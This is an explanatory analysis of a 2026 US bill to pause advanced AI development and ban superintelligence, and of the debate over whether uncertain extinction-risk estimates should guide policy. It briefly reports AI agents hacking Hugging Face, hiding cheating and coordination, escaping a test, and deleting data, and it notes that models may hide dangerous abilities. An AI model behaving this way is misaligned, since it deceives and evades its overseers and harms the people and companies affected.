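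The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

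After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the Department of Artificial Intelligence, a cabinet-level body with a board of scientific advisers. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Unlike the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, this one would bar a developer from selling a model that had failed every test.

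Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms would apply to some company decision-makers and to people acting on their own. Employees who did not make the decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Under what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a company could lose its assets and its right to exist.

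### Whether a regulator could apply the definition

The definition based on ability depends on which humans a system has to exceed. Suppose examiners test a system in 100 fields, and it beats a typical adult in 90 of them but the leading specialist in only 15. It is a superintelligence only if "human" means a typical adult. Today's chatbots already know more law and chemistry than most adults, so that reading could make some of them illegal. The result would also depend on how the examiners divided up the fields. If they split mathematics into 20 subjects, a system that was mainly good at mathematics would be more likely to qualify.

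The sponsors had already narrowed this definition once. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance. The 23 September press release dropped "match", so a system that only equalled people would no longer meet the definition based on ability. Much of what people call artificial general intelligence would fall outside it.

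The definition based on danger is closer to what pessimists fear. It could cover a system that designed pathogens well enough to kill everyone but was useless at anything else. It could also cover a perfectly obedient system, because the definition depends on a system's abilities, not its goals. However, overthrowing one government would not be an existential catastrophe if people could later restore it.

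Officials could not test directly whether a system met this definition, because nobody can safely let one try to disempower humanity. They could measure how well it hacks, copies itself or persuades people, but experts would still disagree about whether those abilities were enough. A model could also become illegal without anyone altering it, because one that could not threaten anyone today might be able to do so once companies had connected it to factories, power grids and weapons.

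Before training, a regulator can calculate how much computing a model will take but not what the model will be able to do. For a standard language model, a common estimate is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers the model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B, which it released for anyone to download in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An official could do this calculation from a company's plans and know before training began that the model would be above the threshold for the pause.

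No similar formula exists for superintelligence. The department could project abilities from smaller models, much as Governor Newsom seemed to want when he vetoed SB 1047, but particular abilities can appear earlier or later than projected. A company could therefore follow an approved plan and discover after training that its system was illegal. The sponsors seem to have allowed for this, since the department would be responsible for supervising the destruction of superintelligence.

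The list of precursor characteristics is more practical because officials could look for them in models that already exist. But some models may already have them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July and tried to hide their cheating and coordination. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, was built to change itself. Read literally, the characteristic of being able to deceive humans applies even to a chatbot that bluffs at poker.

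This part of the bill could therefore affect companies much sooner than the ban on superintelligence. Its severity depends on whether a company would have to destroy a model with one of these abilities or only remove the ability. The sponsors' release refers to supervising "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could often keep the model. But it is difficult to prove that an ability is gone, because the model might only have learned to hide it.

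### Which models the pause would reach

The pause would cover models that the other proposals leave out. Training Llama 3.1 405B took more than 10^25 operations but fewer than the 10^26 threshold in S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is probably in the same range, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The newest models from the leading companies are presumably well above 10^25, though the companies seldom publish the figures.

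A threshold ten times lower also covers much smaller developers. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training with 10^25 operations would then cost about $14 million, compared with $140 million for 10^26. Many start-ups could afford $14 million, and a few universities might. The Act would require these organisations to stop, whereas a reporting rule would only give them more paperwork.

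The lower threshold would also take longer to become outdated as training methods improve, and the yearly adjustments could keep it useful even longer. The bill counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching between them.

People could presumably keep using models released before the pause, but The Standard's account suggests that nobody could change them. On a literal reading, a company that found its chatbot helping users make a pathogen could not retrain it unless the department ordered the change or the rules exempted repairs. A hobbyist who spent $100 fine-tuning a copy of Llama could also break the law. SB 1047 avoided restricting such small projects by covering only very large fine-tuning runs.

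It is unclear how long the pause would last. A department may never be "fully staffed" in the ordinary sense, as the vacancies at the Pentagon's responsible AI office suggest. A President who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving jobs empty, while one who liked AI would have a reason to hire quickly and write weak rules. Congress could reduce both problems by specifying which rules must be in force and setting a deadline for them.

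### The sponsors' argument

Sanders told reporters that if the AI companies' own leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He compares the situation to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. Casar objects to voluntary commitments that let each company decide how much risk to take, arguing that no other industry works that way.

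This argument depends on three claims: the risk is serious, companies cannot reliably control what they are building, and competition keeps them from stopping on their own. None of these requires a precise probability of extinction. The July attack is good evidence for the second claim, but it does not show that a more capable system would be impossible to stop.

Sanders also overstates how much scientists agree. "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity," he said when he introduced the bill. In the latest AI Impacts survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less. It would be more accurate to say that many scientists consider the threat serious. That might be enough to justify a pause, but it is a weaker basis for a permanent ban.

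### A vague crime

A vague definition causes more trouble in a criminal law than in a research programme. S. 2938 also defines superintelligence loosely, but its definition only guides what the Energy Department studies, while a person could go to prison for 20 years under this Act. Courts can strike down a criminal law as unconstitutional if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so vague that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

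In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it left judges unsure how to estimate the risk posed by a type of crime, and how much risk was too much. The bill's definition based on danger might have the same defect, since applying it means judging whether a system could do something no system has ever done. But the Court also said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws under which juries judge the risk of what a defendant actually did, so the bill would not necessarily be struck down.

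The recklessness requirement gives developers some protection, because a person is normally reckless only if he knows of a substantial risk and ignores it. An engineer whose model became superintelligent without warning would probably be innocent, while one who carried on after his own tests had predicted it might not be. In cases between these, courts would have to consider the dispute among experts. A defendant who had read Thorstad's criticism of the power-seeking argument could say he honestly thought the danger was remote, and prosecutors would have to prove otherwise beyond reasonable doubt.

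Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes a reply from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He points out that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. The first point applies well to licensing, where a company can ask the department for a decision before it builds anything, but less well to prison sentences. Congress could limit the criminal penalties to easily identified conduct, such as training above the threshold without a charter or defying an order, and leave disputes about superintelligence to the department.

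### Development abroad

A national ban might move development to another country. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would make it US policy to seek such agreements and to use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Casar cites Cold War agreements as a precedent in remarks excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*.

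But under the American ban, the United States would stop first, without waiting for any agreement, and then try to persuade others. That might make its request more credible, but it would have less to offer in return, whereas American and Soviet negotiators each gave up something the other side also had. If the pause took effect only when China accepted similar limits, the United States would risk less, but development would continue while the two governments talked.

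The compute threshold would be easier to include in a treaty than the definition of superintelligence, because training on that scale needs many chips, which inspectors can count. Enforcement would still get harder as better methods reduced the number of chips needed.

### Lost benefits and a permanent commitment

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). Casar replies that the bill would not pause every AI system and says he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Researchers could still build specialised models below the threshold. Castro's objection is stronger if the best treatments would come from the largest general models.

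The size of this loss depends on how long the restriction lasts. Suppose that superintelligence would save ten million lives a year through better medicine (an invented figure). Counting only a world population of eight billion, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 800. A century's delay would lose a billion lives, so it would have to reduce that chance by more than one in eight. A person could therefore reasonably support the pause but reject the permanent ban on the same estimate of the risk.

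The ban would also be hard to undo if the risk turned out to be small. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to pass another law to reverse it. That would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, and companies that had left the country might not return.

An earlier bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would have halted the construction of AI data centres. It quotes a call from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders for a different kind of prohibition, which would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This condition allows for the possibility that researchers will solve the problem. Experts might never reach such a consensus, but Congress could at least require a formal review of the ban every few years.

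Researchers would also need permission to look for a solution. They sometimes train models to deceive people or evade shutdown to learn how to detect and correct such behaviour. As at Asilomar, the rules could forbid the experiments that would reveal the danger, but an exemption for supervised experiments would allow this work to continue.

A stranger objection follows from Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. If reaching maturity requires superintelligence, a permanent ban could itself be an existential catastrophe. A supporter of the ban can answer that extinction is permanent, while laws seldom last for centuries.

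### Different remedies for the same fear

The bill's supporters make different forecasts. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, calls an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", but he still does not want anyone to take the gamble.

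Others who take superintelligence seriously want something less drastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the risk but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable, verifiable deal to end the race. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who is planning his own AI bill, wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

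Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate. An open letter in July had a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing would control how fast companies develop more powerful systems, while Sanders and Casar would forbid them to build superintelligence. Amodei's plan doesn't need a legal definition of superintelligence, but it would leave companies with much of the discretion that Casar objects to, and Anthropic would profit from continued development.

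Some safety researchers have opposed even a temporary halt. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, then at the research group EleutherAI, argued that researchers learn to control AI partly by working with the most capable models. She also warned that progress could jump when a pause ended, because chips and methods would have improved in the meantime. Belrose was more optimistic about controlling AI than most supporters of a ban are, and she wrote before the incidents of 2026. But her warning does not depend on that optimism, and the department would have to plan for such a jump before lifting the pause.

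These disagreements are mostly about what a law would achieve, so experts who agreed on the probability of extinction could still disagree about this bill. If two people both think there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, one might support a ban because he expects other countries to follow and sees no way to make superintelligence safe, while the other might oppose it because he expects a less careful developer to take the lead.

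### The bill's prospects

Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which also has the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day, and it went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither version has won committee approval, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends. Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January.

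On 4 November, the day after the Democrats won both chambers, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the House bill's original sponsors, called for the party to put the pause, regulation of the industry and the ban at the top of its agenda from the first day. The party's leaders have not settled on any AI bill, and before the election the Los Angeles Times described this one as unlikely to pass. Some support could come from the right, since Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, has joined Sanders in opposing data centres. But Congress would almost certainly have to override a veto from Trump.

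## Whether disagreement is a reason to wait

People who agree on the chance of extinction from AI can still disagree about a ban. Deciding what Congress should do is even harder when experts' estimates of that chance differ by more than a factor of a hundred. Some writers think the estimates are so unreliable that governments should ignore them. Others reply that governments often have to act on risks they cannot measure, and that some precautions impose so little burden that they make sense at almost any estimate.

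### The case against using the estimates

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest argument for ignoring these probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Officials who restrict AI because of a 3% risk of extinction therefore have to be able to explain the 3%, and they think nobody can.

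Most risk estimates are based on past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class, and choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, forecasters have tried using extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Forecasters can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of one.

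A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists can use physics and evidence from thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe and how often one that large should hit Earth. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate how much computing a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates don't help determine whether people could control it.

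The remaining basis for estimating the risk is personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records on other questions are almost no guide to how well they estimate very small risks, which would make those records a poor way to decide which group to trust.

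They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If ε is the lowest probability she will give, the number of forecasts needed to show that she is the worse forecaster is roughly:

1/ε⁴ with the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score

These are two standard ways of marking forecasts. With ε at 0.01, the answers are a hundred million forecasts and a trillion.

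The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough with the logarithmic score, and about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%. A patient researcher could run that test, but it still wouldn't show that someone who predicts rare floods or coups well can also predict extinction well.

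Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so guessing high is safer. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons the figures might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom.

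They oppose restrictions on AI development but still support government policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

### Uncertain does not mean unlikely

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a 2024 Lawfare article, University of Utah law professor Matthew Tokson objects to the principle itself, arguing that it would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. The principle would probably have ruled out the 1977 ozone law too, because a reasonable chemist could still doubt that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer.

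If nobody can justify a 3% estimate of existential risk from AI, nobody can justify a 0.01% estimate either. A reader made a similar point in a comment on an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. The reader was happy to look for policies that help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. The essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is also a forecast about an unprecedented event.

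Tokson thinks experts can do better than guess. He would separately estimate the chances that someone builds a superintelligence, that its goals conflict with people's, and that it then destroys humanity, and then multiply the three estimates. Each step has some precedent. Machines already beat people at chess. One AI system, told to sort data quickly, deleted it all. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

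This is the weaker part of his reply. The fate of other species shows that a more capable species can destroy a less capable one, but not how likely software is to do the same. His three steps, like Carlsmith's six, produce only a guess if the inputs are guesses. He also says that a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10% or more, which was true for only some wordings of the survey question.

His objection to the principle is more persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons not to treat any published figure as a measurement, but a legislator who accepts those reasons still has to decide what to do without a measurement. The burdens of acting and the consequences of being wrong then matter a great deal.

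### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their alternative in a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they expect people to control it by fairly ordinary means. They mainly recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by improving computer security. They oppose keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, because a single failure could then do more damage.

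In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Isaak Mengesha also recommends resilience, but without assuming that AI will turn out to be normal. He argues that even prevention that works 99% of the time will eventually fail, and that companies and governments have hardly planned for what they would do next. He favours robust decision making, in which planners test a policy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for actions that work in many of them. This method suits people who disagree, because they can plan what to do after an event without agreeing on how likely it is.

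Mengesha proposes a public registry of such plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers but cannot improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

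He cites experiments on climate cooperation that show why agreeing on plans in advance might matter. Players could avoid a shared catastrophe by contributing enough money. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted the group to succeed. Disagreement about AI risk could have a similar effect on companies, since each might hesitate to pay for precautions it doubts the others will match.

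Resilience, like the emergency planning in the 2022 act, mainly helps with disasters that people survive. Mengesha accepts that prevention is still the better investment against existential risk.

### A break-even calculation

Some arithmetic shows when the disagreement over probability matters. The calculation is only illustrative, and the costs in it are invented. At the usual federal value per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4.4 quadrillion ($4,400 trillion). Suppose a law costs $5 billion in total, or about $15 per American. It breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by:

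$5 billion ÷ $4.4 quadrillion ≈ 1.1 in a million

A law that costs $1 trillion, as a long pause in AI development might, has to reduce it by 200 times as much, or about 1 in 4,400. How hard that is depends on how large the risk was to begin with:

| Risk of extinction before the law | Share of the risk a $5 billion law must remove | Share a $1 trillion law must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (median AI expert in 2022) | 0.004% | 0.75% |
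| 0.38% (median superforecaster in 2022) | 0.03% | 6% |
| 0.001% (an invented sceptic) | 11% | More than all of it |

The AI expert's estimate of the risk is eight times the superforecaster's, but both would support the cheap law, compulsory incident reports, if it removed even a thousandth of the risk. They could disagree about the expensive law, a pause. If both expected it to remove 2% of the risk, the AI expert would value it at about $2.7 trillion and support it, while the superforecaster would value it at about $340 billion and oppose it. The sceptic would reject the pause even if it were certain to work, and would support the reports only if quite optimistic about them.

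The calculation leaves out people in other countries, future generations and any smaller disasters the law prevents. Counting them would make the law easier to justify. But the calculation treats deaths decades from now as if they would happen today. The $4.4 quadrillion is about 150 times what the country produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. Agencies derive their value of a life from what people give up for small reductions in risk, so the method makes sense only for small reductions.

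### Two objections to the arithmetic

The figures in the table hold only if the law reduces the risk. It might have no effect, or it might increase the risk by driving development abroad or making officials complacent. Suppose the $5 billion law would reduce the risk by 1% if it worked and raise it by 1% if it backfired. To break even, the law would need a 50.2% chance of working if the initial risk is 3%, or a 51.5% chance if the initial risk is 0.38%.

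The case for a law that costs little therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is more likely to help than to harm, and nobody can predict the effects of AI policy well enough to tell a 51% chance of helping from a 49% chance. This objection is weaker against some measures than others. It is easy to describe how a pause could backfire, but harder to see how incident reporting could raise the chance of extinction by as much as it might reduce it.

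The same arithmetic could also justify a programme against almost any imaginable threat. A $5 billion programme would break even if it eliminated a threat with about a one-in-900,000 chance of killing every American, and people could imagine thousands of such threats. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. They add that a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify stopping AI development, so they want a much better basis for the 1%.

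Counting future generations makes this problem far worse. If we count Bostrom's 10^16 future lives instead of 340 million, the $5 billion law would need to reduce the risk by only about 4 in 100 trillion to justify its cost. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments cannot use this kind of argument, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

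Leaving out future people limits the sums but doesn't remove the problem, since the $5 billion example counts only living Americans. Congress would also need a way to choose among speculative threats. It could require evidence for at least one step towards disaster. AI would meet that requirement because AI agents have already escaped a test and attacked a real company, but a threat from aliens would not, because nobody has detected any. Congress could also compare programmes, because money spent on a very unlikely threat can't be spent on pandemics or nuclear weapons.

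### How much Jones would spend

The economist Charles Jones has worked out a fuller version of this calculation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output (GDP) to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large. He takes *s* as the share of GDP that the country should spend on reducing the risk, and derives:

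*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year, so $10 million divided by $56,000 gives about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the product of the three is 1.8%, so the country should spend nearly 1.8% of GDP a year.

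Jones's full model produces much larger numbers. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if people care nothing about future generations. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

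Anyone who quotes Jones's 8.1% should also mention that the best amount to spend is sometimes zero. In his main case, it falls to zero if the assumed risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers the period to 2100. Spread evenly, that is only about 0.05% per decade, so the best amount would again be zero. Jones also assumes how effective the spending would be, because nobody has measured it.

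Jones's assumption also affects the $5 billion law. If spending a year's GDP removes a quarter of the whole risk, the first $5 billion removes about 0.006% of it. That would satisfy the AI expert in the table, who needs 0.004%, but not the superforecaster, who needs 0.03%. For both of them to accept it, even a low-cost law has to work considerably better than Jones expects of spending in general. A law requiring companies to disclose test results they already have might do so, because it would cost little and could change what a whole industry does.

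Jones's estimate is also about spending, such as on safety research, and assumes that companies will develop AI, so it doesn't show that Congress should restrict them. In an earlier paper, he found that fairly large risks of extinction could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer.

### Precaution

Some scholars think officials should rely less on probabilities when they cannot estimate them. Tokson recommends a maximin strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If leaving AI alone could end in extinction and regulating it could at worst make the country poorer, maximin favours regulation.

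The maximin argument for regulation works only if regulation removes the worst case, and no bill before Congress could guarantee that. An auditor might miss the danger, or another country might build a system that the United States had banned. Extinction is then the worst possible outcome under every policy, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one. Tokson avoids this problem by asking whether a rule reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, but answering that requires at least a rough idea of the probability.

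The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a narrower kind of precaution in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He rejects a general duty to prevent every possible harm because regulation can also cause harm, so the duty would forbid both regulating and not regulating. But he thinks officials can reasonably give extra weight to the worst case when a catastrophe is possible and they can't estimate its probability. They should still consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates. On this view, a testing requirement is much easier to defend than a permanent ban.

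### The value of keeping options open

Sunstein also draws on the economic idea that it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open when a decision is hard to reverse and better information may arrive later. Jones cites a similar result from Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if the damage it might do is irreversible.

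The same logic can favour delaying a law. Suppose a pause would cost $1 trillion, and there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, in which case the pause would prevent $20 trillion of harm. These numbers are invented. Pausing now has an expected net benefit of:

10% × $20 trillion − $1 trillion = $1 trillion

If tests over the next two years will reveal whether the danger is real, Congress could wait and pay for the pause only if it is needed:

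10% × ($20 trillion − $1 trillion) = $1.9 trillion

Waiting is the better choice unless Congress would have more than about a 47% chance of acting too late if the danger is real. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion next year may well think the chance is that high, but someone who expects slow progress will not. The dispute over timing can therefore matter more here than the dispute over the probability of extinction.

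Waiting also has no such advantage if nobody learns anything in the meantime. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who think little evidence could change anyone's mind about extinction and point out that few people changed their minds during the 2022 tournament. If they are right, Congress will be no better informed about extinction risk in 2028. They are more hopeful about forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or its performance on realistic tasks, which could at least show whether progress was fast or slow. But somebody has to collect that information, and companies may not share it unless the law requires them to.

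Both regulation and its absence can have permanent effects. Researchers who leave because of a ban may not come back after Congress repeals it. Without regulation, a company may release a model's weights, which it cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Sunset clauses and mandatory reviews make a mistaken law easier to correct, though neither can undo what happened while the law was in force.

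### What RAND's panel preferred

Experts who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe may still doubt that any law would help. Romanosky and colleagues questioned 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy for RAND in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, the panel assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures that might motivate developers to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm.

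The panel considered two measures the most promising, incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards. It considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. Members came closer to agreeing on what would not work than on what would. The panel was uncertain whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and by the end it had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them.

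These results count against the audits in the FRONTIER Act, but less than they seem to. The panel thought Congress was unlikely to pass comprehensive measures within five to ten years, so some of its pessimism about feasibility presumably reflected doubts about Congress. An expectation that Congress won't act is a poor reason for a senator to vote against a bill. The panel also had only 24 members, and they answered before California passed SB 53 and before the attack on Hugging Face.

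Romanosky and colleagues also suggest legal safe harbours, which would protect researchers from being sued for looking for dangerous faults in AI systems. This could appeal to both sides of the argument about extinction, because it wouldn't restrict any company's development and would produce evidence while Congress decided what else to do.

### Public opinion

The public is less divided than experts. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll of 2,140 American adults from late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In that poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

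This is good evidence that members of both parties could support a safety law without defying their voters, but it isn't evidence that the risk is large. Most respondents have no special knowledge of AI, and many had probably heard the same warnings from the same executives. Majority support also doesn't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, which is meant to protect people who reasonably disagree with the majority.

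Congress also can't learn from the poll how much to give up for safety. About as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and most also thought economic growth was highly important. A person can call all three very important without choosing between them, but a law that slowed AI might protect some jobs and eliminate others. Support for human control could mean support for an off switch, a licence or a ban. AP-NORC also found that 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well.

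Fewer Americans fear extinction from AI than fear losing control to it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% of Americans (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans) saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. In the same poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This loss of independence resembles the gradual handover of control that most of the bills in Congress barely address.

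CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and people generally preferred to slow it down. But most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Congress could satisfy both preferences only if China slowed down too, or if the law delayed American companies by less than their lead over China.
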